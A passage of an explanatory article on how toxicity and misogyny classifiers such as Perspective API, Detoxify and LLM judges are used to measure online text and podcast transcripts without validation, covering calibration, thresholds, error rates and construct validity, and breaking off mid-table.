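# Toxicity and misogyny classifiers used as measurements without validation

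## What toxicity and misogyny classifiers do and what their scores mean

A toxicity classifier is a computer model that estimates how likely people are to judge a piece of text rude, abusive or hateful, normally as a number between 0 and 1. A misogyny classifier is the same kind of model, trained on text that people have labelled for hostility or contempt towards women. Toxicity classifiers grew out of comment moderation. *When computers learn to swear*, Google's 2017 announcement of the best-known one, described a New York Times team that read about 11,000 comments a day but could open comments on only a tenth of the paper's articles. Such a team can use the scores to start with the comments most likely to need removing.

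Researchers, companies and public bodies have since used the same models to measure large bodies of text. They run a classifier over the text, count how many pieces score high, and publish the count as a rate or a ranking. Unlike a moderator, someone who sees only the published percentage usually can't read the comments behind the high scores and overrule the model. Whether such a number can be reported as a fact about the content depends partly on how it is produced.

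### From comments to a flag

Building a classifier starts with collecting text. The *Research* page of Jigsaw, the Google unit that developed the 2017 classifier, lists two of the largest public collections: about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia talk pages, where editors argue over articles, and about 2 million from Civil Comments, a news-site commenting platform that shut down in 2017. The kind of text, the period, the platform and the speakers make up the classifier's training domain. Running the classifier on anything else is out-of-domain use.

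People then label the comments. Rieder and Skop (2021), in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, reconstructed how Jigsaw did this. Crowd workers saw each comment without the surrounding conversation and rated it on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". Their instructions contained eight examples and defined toxicity, roughly, as rudeness, disrespect or anything else that might drive a user out of the conversation. Critics dispute both the wording of this definition and the way Jigsaw applied it. At least ten workers rated each comment, and Jigsaw merged their ratings into one label. According to Jigsaw's later developer notes, reproduced on ModsysML's *Google* page, three to ten people rate each comment and the label is the share who call it toxic, so six out of ten gives 0.6.

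Developers now usually train a classifier by fine-tuning a language model such as BERT, which has already learned general patterns of English from a large body of text. They add a small output layer, feed in the labelled comments, and repeatedly adjust the model's internal weights to reduce the difference between its outputs and the labels. The model learns whatever wording occurred with each label in that collection, and the training procedure does not separate the wording that made a comment offensive from wording that happened to appear alongside it.

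The finished model returns a score for any text, even text quite unlike what it was trained on. To count toxic texts, the user picks a threshold and treats everything above it as toxic. Jigsaw's notes suggest that social scientists try 0.7 or 0.9, but some studies have counted posts with lower scores. *Toxicity in State Sponsored Information Operations* (2025) counted a post as toxic if any of six scores, including insult and profanity, passed 0.5, and *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) lists a post with a score of 0.327 as toxic. The choice of threshold can largely determine the result. In *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020) counted toxic tweets sent to Ivan Lewis, a British parliamentary candidate, during the 2017 election campaign. They found two at a threshold of 0.8 and ten at 0.7.

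### The tools in use

Perspective API is a free web-based classifier that Google launched in February 2017. A program sends it a text and gets back a toxicity score, plus scores for other attributes, such as threat and identity attack, if requested. It covers 18 languages. The often-quoted figure of 500 million requests a day comes from a Jigsaw press release of February 2021. A later Jigsaw page, *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI*, gives a figure of almost two billion a day. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service closes on 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users move to a replacement.

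Detoxify is the open-source alternative to Perspective that researchers use most often. Laura Hanu and the company Unitary built a model from the data of each of three public competitions that Jigsaw had run. Anyone can download Detoxify and keep a fixed version, which Perspective never allowed. But Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that the training data reflect Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. According to its documentation, Detoxify also scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent.

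Misogyny classifiers are trained on much smaller collections, mostly of tweets. In *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BERT on a standard English corpus with 4,000 training texts. Their method discourages the model from relying on single words. People had labelled 45% of the texts misogynistic, far more than one would expect in ordinary conversation. Such corpora depend on keyword searches, and the researchers measured how closely this corpus's topics matched its search terms. The corpus scored 0.858, where a score above 0.7 indicates high selection bias.

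An LLM judge is a large language model that a researcher prompts to label or score text, without training it on labelled comments for that task. Whoever writes the prompt chooses the definition of toxicity. LLM judges are the likely successors to Perspective, but they can differ widely from human raters in how much text they label toxic. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 to label 1.25 million news comments from Civil Comments. The original crowd raters had labelled 7.6% of them toxic by majority vote. Haiku flagged 22%, and the larger Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged 27% of a 5% sample. Among comments the crowd considered harmless, Haiku flagged 12% of those with no form of the word "you" and 51% of those with four or more.

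### Counting the errors

Suppose people have labelled 1,000 comments and a classifier has scored them. The comments in this table are invented.

| | Classifier flags it | Classifier does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People call it toxic | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| People call it harmless | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of toxic comments that the classifier flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless comments that it flags, here 95 of 950, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged comments that people would call toxic, here 40 of 135, or 30%. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, here 0.43. It is high only when both precision and recall are high.

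The classifier flags 13.5% of comments, but only 5% are toxic. A researcher who had only the classifier's output would report 13.5% and could not detect the error from that output. Harmless comments outnumber toxic ones by 19 to 1, so with a false positive rate of 10%, most of the flagged comments are harmless.

Yue and Vance's data show the same thing with real comments. In their 5% sample, Haiku flagged 65% of the comments that the crowd called toxic and 19% of the rest. Only 7.5% of the sample was toxic, so roughly one in five flagged comments was toxic by the crowd's standard.

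### What a score of 0.7 means

Perspective learned from the share of raters who applied a label to a comment, so its score does not measure how severe the comment is. A mild insult that everyone recognises can get a higher share than a threat in unusual words. The score is easily read as severity, though, and *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* describes a score of 1 as indicating "very toxic content". Jigsaw's documentation, as quoted by a user in a GitHub question about Detoxify, gives "You are an idiot" as a comment that might score 0.8. One of the examples in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, a post that calls on readers to shoot "criminals" with "dirty intentions" towards women, scored 0.399. Few people would call the insult twice as severe as that post. *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025), a study of posts about immigration, used LLM judges to measure severity because Perspective does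 not.

Jigsaw encouraged people to read a score of 0.7 as meaning that seven out of ten people would find the comment toxic, and *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) repeats this interpretation. There is no basis for reading the score as meaning that 70% of the text is toxic. Jigsaw's interpretation fits the way it built its labels, but whether it holds for a given body of text is an empirical question of calibration. A classifier is calibrated if about 70% of the texts it scores at 0.7 deserve the label.

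A Perspective score may not match the probability that a comment is toxic on the forum being studied. Hartmann and colleagues report, from Jigsaw's technical documentation, that the scores are normalised to a dataset in which half the comments are toxic. If a comment has a 70% chance of being toxic in such a dataset, the same wording has, other things equal, about an 11% chance on a forum where 5% of comments are toxic, because harmless comments that look like it are much more common there relative to toxic ones.

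Vidgen and colleagues measured the gap between Perspective scores and how often tweets were judged toxic. From 8.93 million tweets that mentioned or replied to candidates in the 2017 election, they drew 1,000 with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1. Five trained annotators labelled each tweet without seeing its score. Tweets that scored about 0.7 had roughly a 20% chance of being toxic by majority vote. If the classifier were calibrated, about 500 tweets in the sample would be toxic. Even the strictest annotator found only 103, and the most lenient found 12, so the count also depends a good deal on who labels the tweets.

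Other raters were more willing to call comments toxic, but still did so less often than the scores predicted. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, asked 17,280 Americans to rate comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Only half of the participants agreed that a comment was toxic when Perspective put the chance of toxicity at 90%.

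The scores can still be useful for ranking. In the election sample, Perspective scored a randomly chosen toxic tweet higher than a randomly chosen harmless one about 90% of the time. That helps a moderator who wants to see the worst comments first, but the scores didn't match the actual probabilities of toxicity, which matters a great deal to someone counting toxic comments. Vidgen and colleagues reduced this mismatch by using the human labels to fit a curve that converts raw scores to probabilities. On tweets they had held back, the average squared error fell from 0.25 to 0.06. The curve is valid for those tweets, but another body of text needs its own.

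### What validation means

Validating a classifier for a particular use means comparing its output with human labels on a random sample of the material the published number will cover. If the number is about podcasts, the sample has to come from those podcasts. People label the sample using an explicit definition of what the study is meant to measure (the construct), ideally without seeing the scores, and the researcher fills in a table like the one above. If the study compares groups, each group needs enough labelled texts to show whether the errors differ between them. For example, Haiku's errors with the word "you" would distort any comparison between people who address each other a lot and people who don't.

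Whether the checked posts were sampled at random affects what a validation can show. *Toxicity in State Sponsored Information Operations* compared Perspective with two human annotators, who agreed with it on 89.7% and 92.8% of posts. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.79 and 0.85. Together, these figures imply that chance agreement was only about 50%, which happens when roughly half of the checked posts are toxic. So unless about half the posts in the influence campaigns were toxic, the check used a balanced sample. The check is decent evidence that Perspective can tell toxic posts from harmless ones in that material, but it doesn't show how many of the flags in the full collection were false.

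A correlation with human ratings doesn't show whether a classifier's scores are too high or too low overall. *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* reports a correlation of 0.77 between its OpenAI judge and human ratings, but a judge could reach that figure while rating every post a point too high.

Developers test their classifiers before release, and the results often look excellent. Detoxify's documentation gives a score of 98.64 out of 100 for its first model. Such a figure comes from a test set, a part of the labelled collection that the developers kept out of training. The test set shares the collection's platform, period, search terms and labelling instructions, and usually its proportion of toxic text. That proportion alone can greatly change a classifier's precision. If 450 of the 1,000 invented comments had been toxic, as in the misogyny corpus, the classifier would have had a precision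 of 87% instead of 30%, with the same recall and false positive rate.

A test set also has the flaws of the training data. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* reports that Perspective performed well on its test data, but users then found that it flagged harmless comments because they named a race, religion or gender. Jigsaw checked the training set and found that most comments with such words were labeled toxic. On test data with the same skew, this mistake raises a classifier's score. Attanasio and colleagues avoided this problem for misogyny by also testing on template sentences that Debora Nozza and others had published in 2019. Half of these sentences are hateful and half are not, and both halves contain the same words for women. Plain BERT, fine-tuned on the corpus, had an F1 (averaged over both classes) of about 70% on the held-out texts and 58% on the templates. Their improved version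 scored 71% on the held-out texts and 63% on the templates.

A classifier can fail on new material even when it comes from the same platform as the training data. Besides Perspective, Vidgen and colleagues tested a widely used hate speech classifier on election tweets, and Thomas Davidson and colleagues had trained that classifier on tweets too. However high the score, the actual probability that a tweet was hateful never rose above 0.4. Vidgen and colleagues suspect the cause is the keywords used to collect the training data, since people who abuse British parliamentary candidates probably use different words.

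## Case reports: podcast transcripts scored by classifiers trained on written posts

Podcasts differ more from these training collections than one set of tweets differs from another. The hosts speak, often for an hour or more, and software transcribes them. Two research groups have nevertheless run classifiers trained on written text over thousands of podcast episodes, and both published enough detail for outsiders to trace their numbers. A Canadian group built ManoWhisper, a searchable website that counts misogynistic and hateful sentences. A group based mostly at the Indian Institute of Technology Kharagpur ranked American political podcasts by how many of their episodes contain toxic speech.

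### How ManoWhisper counts sentences

*Infrastructures of Listening* (Ruest, Wiens and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of more than 90,000 podcast episodes, or over 100,000 hours of audio, far more than a research team could listen to. The shows come from conspiracy networks, white supremacist movements, the alt-right and the "manosphere" (online communities organised around male grievance).

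A script checks each show's feed and downloads new episodes. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, turns the audio into a transcript with time codes. Other scripts split the transcript into sentences and run two classifiers, one for misogyny and one for hate speech, on each sentence separately. The website counts the flagged sentences, and visitors can sort a show's episodes by misogyny or hate speech count. They can also open a chart of an episode's scores over time and click on a peak to read the passage, with the flagged lines highlighted. Ruest and colleagues do not state the threshold for counting a sentence.

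The website sorts episodes by the number of flagged sentences rather than the share, so a three-hour episode can outrank a much more hostile half-hour one. The tool also records each episode's total number of sentences, which lets users calculate the share themselves.

Scoring each sentence alone removes the conversation around it. Karmvir Padda, a member of the team, quotes an example in her doctoral dissertation, *Misogyny and Extremism Across Forums, Podcasts, and Manifestos* (2026), though for another purpose. Andrew Tate, a former kickboxer with a large following among young men, asks on his podcast who knows what is good for women and answers, "Their father." The answer makes the point of the passage, but those two words alone contain nothing a classifier could use to recognize it. A classifier can also make the opposite error and flag a host who reads out a misogynistic post in order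 to attack it, because the sentence is the same as in the original post.

### What the two classifiers learned from

The misogyny classifier is the improved version of BERT that Attanasio and colleagues trained on 4,000 tweets and tested on another 1,000, all from a 2018 competition in detecting misogyny. It corrected some typical mistakes of plain BERT, which had flagged a #MeToo tweet by a rape victim, a tweet quoting song lyrics and insults aimed at men.

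The improved model still makes many mistakes. A rough calculation from the published F1 scores and the share of hateful texts in each test suggests that it flagged about 77% of the misogynistic held-out tweets and 34% of the harmless ones. On the template sentences, the figures are about 86% of the hateful ones and 57% of the harmless ones. Attanasio and colleagues regard the templates as a simulation of new data, and write that a model that performs poorly on them is unfit for real-world use. They don't say what counts as poor performance, and their model had the highest F1 on the templates of the models they compared. Even so, a classifier that flags more than half of the harmless sentences in such a test needs checking before anyone applies it to a new kind of text.

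The hate speech classifier was trained on a very different collection, much of which never appeared online. Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, began with a model trained on 468,928 entries from 11 older datasets, including several widely used collections of tweets. They asked 20 trained annotators to write entries that would fool the model, and retrained it on those entries after each of four rounds. The annotators invented some entries and made others by changing an existing entry just enough to reverse its label, for example by replacing "black people" with "the local council". In the last two rounds they adapted material from real hate sites. The finished collection has 41,255 entries, 54% of them hateful. Women are the second most common target, after black people, so a single sentence in a podcast can add to both of ManoWhisper's counts.

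This training worked well by the project's own tests. On HateCheck, a suite of test cases for hate speech classifiers, accuracy rose from 60% for the first model to 95% for the last. But in the second round, the model did well on test entries from the same annotators as the training entries, and performance "dropped substantially" on entries by annotators whose work the researchers had kept out of training. Those annotators had the same training and instructions as the others and were writing for the same project. Podcast hosts differ more from the original annotators than they did, so this finding should worry anyone who wants to use the model on speech.

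Vidgen, Thrush and their co-authors responded by having annotators who had not contributed to the training data write about half of each test set, which makes the later results more credible. They also warn that earlier systems were often unsuitable for measuring online hate because of their errors, and they list a change of platform, such as from Twitter to the social network Gab, among the causes of missed hate. Their own model may be more robust than those systems, but they did not test it on speech.

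Ruest and colleagues write that ManoWhisper's classifiers were "trained on large datasets and validated against human annotations". A dataset of 4,000 tweets is hard to describe as large. The original papers did validate the classifiers against human annotations of tweets, templates and adversarial entries, but Ruest and colleagues give no accuracy figure for podcast transcripts. They compared several candidate classifiers before choosing these two, giving priority to models with published methods and documented training data, but they report no results from that comparison. Documented training data is a good reason to prefer a model because it lets others see how much the new material differs from the training data, but it doesn't show how many errors the model makes on the new material.

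### From indicators to percentages

Ruest and colleagues, who built ManoWhisper, say that the classifiers produce both false positives and false negatives, and that users should treat the scores as "indicators rather than definitive judgments". In their view, the scores are most useful for finding episodes or moments to investigate and should not serve as standalone evidence of harm. They say that they always check the results by reading the transcripts closely, but admit that the software cannot stop other users from extracting the scores and skipping this step.

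This matters because people outside the team use the tool. According to Ruest and colleagues, the site's users include organisations that study extremism and people working on provincial and federal government consultations and research, including at Public Safety Canada, the federal department responsible for national security. Ruest and colleagues decline to give details because the work is sensitive, so it is unclear whether these users rely on the counts or only search the transcripts by keyword, which requires neither classifier.

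In a study of how Tate and the white nationalist Nick Fuentes talk about femininity, the team used flagged sentences to choose passages for close reading, which fits its stated position. But in the paper that presents ManoWhisper, Ruest and colleagues also describe noting when a show's misogyny scores "spike in response to particular political events". Comparing scores over time in this way requires an error rate that stays roughly constant as the subject changes. If a news event makes a host talk about women for an hour, false alarms could rise along with hostile remarks.

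Comparing speakers raises a similar problem. *All you have to do is publicly execute a few women*, by MacDonald, Wiens and colleagues, examines how podcasters reacted to a 2024 speech in which the American football player Harrison Butker told women graduating from a Catholic college that marriage and motherhood were their true vocation. The researchers ran the two classifiers on episodes by Fuentes and by Ben Shapiro, a more mainstream conservative commentator. They report a "significantly higher prevalence" of flagged hate speech and misogyny in Fuentes's episodes and illustrate it with charts of one episode by each man, but they give no error rate for either speaker.

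From a close reading of the transcripts rather than the scores, MacDonald and colleagues argue that Shapiro conveys much the same message about women as Fuentes, in language that more people will accept. If they are right, the gap between the two men's scores partly reflects how harshly they speak, and a classifier that responds to harsh wording will understate the misogyny in Shapiro's show.

Padda's dissertation goes furthest in treating the classifier's output as a measurement. She analysed 1,834 episodes by Tate, Fuentes and Gavin McInnes, the founder of the far-right group the Proud Boys, and reports that the misogyny classifier flagged about 4.6% of Tate's speech, 2.9% of Fuentes's and 4.5% of McInnes's. She concludes from these low shares that misogyny in the three shows works less through slurs than through paternalism, irony and other less openly violent talk. The passages she quotes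 provide reasonable support for this, but the percentages add little, because they would be just as low if the classifier had missed a lot of open misogyny. Padda says she chose the classifier because earlier research had widely used and validated it, and because it suits informal, conversational text. She reports no comparison with human labels on the podcasts themselves.

The error rates from the tweets cannot be used to correct her percentages. A classifier that flagged 34% of harmless sentences would flag about a third of any podcast, and this one flagged less than 5%. Its false positive rate must therefore be much lower on podcasts than on the tweets, probably because the harmless tweets were unusually hard cases. They came from keyword searches, so many contained an insult or a sexual word, whereas most sentences in a long conversation have nothing to do with women. The precision on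 podcasts is still unknown, and even a false positive rate of 3% would account for most of the sentences flagged in Tate's show.

The differences between the three men are no easier to interpret. Fuentes has the lowest share of sentences classified as misogynistic, yet Padda describes him as saying that women should be subordinate "forever" and as explaining on air how to punch a woman. Her topic analysis also found antisemitic and white supremacist themes among his most common, so he may spend less time on women. If so, his lower share is not a good measure of how hostile he is when he does talk about them. A fairer comparison would label a random sample of each man's sentences and count those about women separately.

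ManoWhisper's design is well suited to finding passages. A researcher who reads every flagged sentence before using it can discard the false alarms, so low precision adds reading time but does not corrupt the findings. Missed passages are a more serious limitation even for this use, because someone who starts with the highest-scoring episodes will mostly read the kinds of misogyny that the classifier detects. The keyword search partly addresses this. To measure how much misogyny a show contains, or to compare it with another show, the team would need a validation sample of transcript sentences, including ones that the classifier did not flag.

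### Ranking political podcasts with Perspective

Rizwan, Deb and colleagues (2025) did check their classifier on podcasts in *Toxicity Begets Toxicity*, the study from Kharagpur. They collected 12,322 episodes from 2022 and 2023 of 52 American political podcasts, 31 right-leaning and 21 left-leaning. They mainly studied how conversations become toxic and calm down again, but they also used the scores to rank the shows.

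The researchers transcribed the audio with Whisper and used other software to separate the speakers. They then cut each speaker's turn into chunks of 17 seconds, the median length of a turn, and sent the text of each chunk to Perspective. They grouped up to four consecutive chunks by the same speaker into a segment of about a minute and gave it the highest score of any chunk in it. A segment that scored 0.7 or more counted as toxic, a threshold they took from the part of Perspective's documentation about supporting human moderators. An episode counted as toxic if it had at least one toxic segment, and the ranking shows the percentage of each podcast's episodes that counted as toxic.

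Some of the results are below, with the political leaning that the authors assigned.

| Podcast | Leaning | Episodes | Average length in minutes | Episodes with a toxic segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get Off My Lawn | Right | 24 | 61 | 100% |
| Lovett or Leave It | Left | 119 | 70 | 99% |
| Mark Levin Podcast | Right | 440 | 103 | 86% |
| Pod Save America | Left | 230 | 60 | 81% |
| The Ben Shapiro Show | Right | 229 | 48 | 27% |
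| The Rachel Maddow Show | Left | 141 | 55 | 16% |
| Bannon's War Room | Right | 1,184 | 54 | 15% |
| Bill O'Reilly's No Spin News | Right | 1,117 | 18 | 6% |

How toxic the podcasts appear depends heavily on the unit of measurement. Across all the shows, 37% of episodes have at least one toxic segment. Yet the 15,758 toxic segments that Rizwan and colleagues analysed lasted at most 68 seconds each, so they make up less than 3% of roughly 10,800 hours of audio. McInnes's show, Get Off My Lawn, appears in both groups' data. All 24 episodes in Rizwan and colleagues' study counted as toxic, while Padda's classifier flagged 4.5% of his speech as misogynistic. The two figures are compatible because they measure different constructs in different units, but either could be used in a headline about the show. Episode length also affects the ranking, because a longer episode gives the classifier more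 chances to flag something.

The order of the shows also depends on what Perspective counts as toxic. Rizwan and colleagues justify studying podcasts partly by citing Steve Bannon, whose podcast they link to the coordination of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. His show ranks near the bottom of the table, far below Pod Save America. The words they found typical of toxic segments include "idiot", "stupid", "moron" and several swear words. A ranking based on such language measures how often people on a show are rude, and a calmly worded call to storm a building might not affect it.

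Giving each segment its highest chunk score also affects the study's findings about toxic speech. Rizwan and colleagues report that toxic segments last longer than those around them, and infer that speakers talk for longer when they are at their most toxic. But a segment with four chunks has four chances to reach 0.7, while a short reply has one. Longer segments would therefore be over-represented among the toxic ones even if toxicity had nothing to do with length. This could also explain the finding that toxic segments repeat more words, since longer texts generally do. Comparing single chunks of equal length could separate the two explanations.

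### What the checks on Perspective establish

Rizwan and colleagues tested the 0.7 threshold in three ways. They ran two Detoxify models on the segments that Perspective had scored above it, and the models agreed in nearly 93% of cases. They gave the same segments and Perspective's definition of toxicity to GPT-4o, a large language model, which classified 86% of them as toxic. Two expert annotators also read 100 of the segments, chosen at random, and the researchers report that 86 were toxic, vulgar or attacking. The annotators agreed well with each other (Cohen's kappa of 0.69). The published results cover only right-leaning podcasts, although the researchers say that left-leaning ones showed the same trends.

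The agreement with Detoxify is the weakest evidence of the three because Detoxify and Perspective were both trained on Jigsaw's data. If training on that data led Perspective to treat a harmless swear word as toxic, it probably led Detoxify to make the same mistake. GPT-4o is a more independent check because its developers did not build it to reproduce Jigsaw's labels. But it is an LLM judge, and such judges can label comments toxic much more readily than people do, as Claude Haiku did with the Civil Comments data.

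The human check is the most informative because people read the actual transcripts and the researchers drew the segments at random. In the sample of 100, the precision of the toxic label was 86%, and the true figure probably lies between about 78% and 91%. That is far higher than the 30% in the invented example of 1,000 comments, and it is good evidence that Perspective can pick out coarse or aggressive speech in a podcast transcript. However, the annotators were told to follow Perspective's definition, which is based on rudeness and disrespect, yet the 86 segments include some that were merely vulgar for a live show. Friends who swear while telling a joke can be vulgar without being disrespectful to anyone. The paper does not report how many of the 86 segments were merely vulgar.

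None of these checks measures recall, because every segment in them had already scored at least 0.7. Nobody read a sample of the lower-scoring segments to see what Perspective had missed. At 68 seconds or less per segment, the 10,800 hours of audio contain about 570,000 segments, nearly all of them unflagged. If annotators would call 1% of the unflagged segments toxic, Perspective missed about 5,500 toxic segments, and its recall is about 71%. If they would call 3% toxic, recall falls to about 45%. The same two annotators could have read a few hundred unflagged segments to get a rough idea of which figure is closer.

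Ranking the shows requires still more validation, because the ranking depends on error rates being similar from show to show. Five podcasts account for 63.6% of the toxic segments on the right-leaning side. A random sample of 100 of those segments would be expected to include about 64 from these five shows and 36 from the other 26, an average of between one and two each. That is too few to show whether Perspective raises more false alarms on a comedy show than on a news programme, or misses more on a show with a soft-spoken host. Any comparison between left and right has the same problem. A toxic segment appears in 47% of left-leaning episodes and 33% of right-leaning ones, but the published checks leave out the left, and two shows, Conversations with Coleman and the MeidasTouch podcast, are on both lists.

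In a footnote, Rizwan and colleagues advise caution in interpreting prevalence results because their dataset covers only a small subset of political podcasts. This is a sensible warning about the choice of shows, but adding more podcasts would not correct the classifier's errors. Their conclusion is less careful, and describes a "high prevalence of toxicity (detected with high confidence)". If the 86% refers to the flagged segments, it supports the claim of high confidence, but it can't support the claim of high prevalence without an estimate of how much toxicity Perspective missed.

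The study does show that these podcasts contain thousands of passages that most people would find rude, aggressive or vulgar, and that Perspective can find many of them. This is enough for its main purpose, which was to collect heated exchanges and study how they develop. Rizwan and colleagues also propose real-time monitoring that would warn hosts and guests when a conversation becomes toxic and, in extreme cases, stop the recording automatically. With a precision of 86%, about one warning in seven would be a false alarm, even by a standard that counts vulgarity as toxic. They call for an audit of the whole pipeline, from transcription to scoring, before anyone uses it where the stakes are high.

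## Surveys of the literature: what the scores were defined to measure and how researchers used them

The Kharagpur group's choice of Perspective was ordinary. Hartmann and colleagues searched the literature and found 241 papers that use or study the tool. In most of them, as in the podcast study, the findings are based on Perspective's scores. Whether researchers can answer their questions with those scores depends first on what Jigsaw meant by toxicity.

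### How 241 papers used Perspective

Hartmann and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, which collects papers in computational linguistics, and two general databases, Web of Science and OpenAlex, and found 768 records. After removing duplicates and irrelevant papers, they obtained the full text of 397 and judged that 229 used Perspective. Most of the others had used Jigsaw's competition data but not the tool itself. They found 12 more papers by tracing citations of the datasets they were archiving.

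The first author sorted the papers by hand, relying mainly on the passages around each mention of Perspective. As a check, a language model, GPT-5-mini, sorted the same passages, and its labels for type of use matched the author's in 80% of cases. The author reconsidered every disagreement and changed three labels.

| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| Baseline against which researchers compare other classifiers | 83 |
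| Evaluating language models | 61 |
| Measuring online discourse | 50 |
| Filtering training data for language models | 29 |
| Critique of Perspective itself | 18 |

Of these papers, 140 used Perspective as a measuring instrument to evaluate language models, measure discourse or filter training data. The true number is probably much higher. In January 2024, Google Scholar listed more than 1,400 documents that mentioned Perspective API, although many of them may only mention it. Half of the 768 records came from the ACL Anthology and only 14 from Web of Science, so the survey may also under-represent work by political scientists and communication scholars.

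Hartmann and colleagues do not report in how many of the 140 papers researchers compared the scores with human labels on their own material. The survey is good evidence that researchers depended on Perspective, but we can't tell from it how often they did so without checking the scores.

The 83 baseline papers do compare Perspective with human labels, but Hartmann and colleagues argue that these comparisons do little to validate it. Some test collections are labelled for something else, such as offensive language, so the result shows only how closely Perspective's scores match those labels. Labels for toxicity usually derive from Jigsaw's own labelling scheme, so a good result shows that Perspective reproduces that scheme. The podcast study's comparison with Detoxify has the same weakness.

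### From a concept to a score

Social scientists have long measured things that nobody can observe directly. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, give the example of socioeconomic status, a person's social and economic position relative to others. A researcher who measures it by income will underestimate the status of a wealthy artist with a low income. More accurate income data would not correct this error, because income is only part of socioeconomic status.

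Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe how to turn a concept into a measurement. Researchers start with everything people might mean by a word and narrow it to an explicit definition of what they will measure, called the construct. They then build an instrument, such as a classifier or instructions for annotators, and apply it to their material.

Researchers who want to know how often a chatbot demeans social groups could choose the groups and list the ways of demeaning them that they will count, such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease. Annotators would then count each one. Without needing to know how a classifier works, a colleague could object that the list leaves out slurs, and a disabled reader could object that it leaves out calling disabled people "inspirational".

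According to Wallach and colleagues, machine learning researchers often go straight from a concept to an instrument for measuring it, which makes it hard to know exactly what they have measured.

Construct validity is the extent to which measurements capture the concept they are meant to measure. Jacobs and Wallach treat it as a matter of degree that needs several kinds of evidence. Validating toxicity scores would include checking whether they miss politely worded abuse and whether they also rise with something else, such as swearing among friends. Agreement with another measure helps only if someone has validated that measure. Evidence from one setting may not hold in another, so Wallach and colleagues want researchers to re-examine validity whenever they use an instrument in a new context.

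They also call checking an instrument against labelled data "a single, very narrow definition of validity". In the podcast study, for example, the two annotators applied Perspective's own definition of toxicity, so comparing their labels with the tool's scores could not have exposed a fault in that definition.

### Jigsaw's definition and the labels behind it

Rieder and Skop trace Jigsaw's project to a meeting between its developers and women targeted by Gamergate, an online harassment campaign that began in 2014. The developers concluded that abuse makes people stop expressing themselves or leave conversations. They also cited a Pew survey in which 27% of American internet users said they had decided not to post something after seeing someone harassed.

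Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave the discussion. This definition suits a newspaper that wants to keep its readers talking. It is awkward as a construct because it includes a prediction about how other people will behave, and that prediction may be wrong.

Hartmann and colleagues cite three studies that cast doubt on it. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and others found in an experiment that removing toxic content from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there and the amount they read. Rathje and others found that hostility towards the opposing group was the strongest predictor of shares and retweets on Facebook and Twitter. Saveski and others found that toxic conversations on Twitter produced larger and deeper trees of replies than other conversations.

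These findings are compatible with toxic comments driving some people away. A long thread may consist of a few people fighting after everyone else has left, and the person under attack may leave while onlookers keep reading. The experiment is harder to discount, but it measured the behaviour of people reading a feed, most of whom were presumably not the targets. Hartmann and colleagues reasonably conclude that the same text can repel some readers and engage others. Readers also differ in what they consider toxic, and one score per text cannot represent either difference. Kumar and colleagues found that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a randomly chosen comment toxic.

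The raters who labelled Jigsaw's training data were given a looser rule than the published definition. Rieder and Skop quote the raters' instructions, which cover a comment that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable "or otherwise somewhat likely" to make a user leave or give up on sharing their perspective. The published definition requires both features. "You absolute muppet, that's brilliant" might count as rude, and so as toxic under the instructions, even if everyone in the conversation laughs and stays. If raters followed the instructions, their labels cover more comments than the definition does.

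The raters also had little basis for predicting whether anyone would leave, because Jigsaw showed them each comment without its conversation. Their labels probably reflect how rude the wording looked more than its likely effect on a discussion. Conversation AI, the Jigsaw team behind Perspective, described the first model in a way that fits this better, saying that it scored a text by its similarity to comments people had called toxic.

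Perspective scores a comment using no more of the conversation than the raters had, so an insult receives the same score whether the speaker aims it at a friend or a stranger. This can systematically bias a count of toxic comments. *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations* reports that annotators judged a higher proportion of samples toxic when they had contextual information. In other material, context might lower the proportion by revealing that an apparent insult was a joke.

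Hartmann and colleagues cite a finding that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each input (roughly 85 words), a limit that Jigsaw's documentation does not mention. The 17-second chunks in the podcast study would normally fit within this limit, but an insult in the third paragraph of a long forum post would not affect the post's score.

Jigsaw defines each of Perspective's attributes other than toxicity, such as insult and identity attack, in one sentence and does not explain how they relate to toxicity or whether the list is complete. Researchers mostly use only the toxicity score. Averaging it over a whole forum would avoid the need to choose a threshold, but the average would tend to overstate the share of toxic comments because Jigsaw normalised the scores to an even split of toxic and harmless comments.

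### Asking about one thing and measuring another

Other researchers use "toxicity" differently. Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025), in *Something Just Like TRuST*, blame inconsistent definitions for slow progress in preventing toxic output from language models. Their definition includes content that "promotes harm", which clearly covers a calm call to storm a government building, whereas whether that call is toxic under Jigsaw's definition depends on whether a rater finds it unreasonable.

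Studies that use toxicity scores are often about something else again. The table separates five constructs that researchers easily confuse. The examples are invented.

| Construct | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, as Jigsaw defines it | Rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments that are likely to make someone leave | "Shut up, you clown, nobody wants you here." |
| Political incivility | Breaches of the norms of respectful political debate | "The senator has lied to voters for twenty years." |
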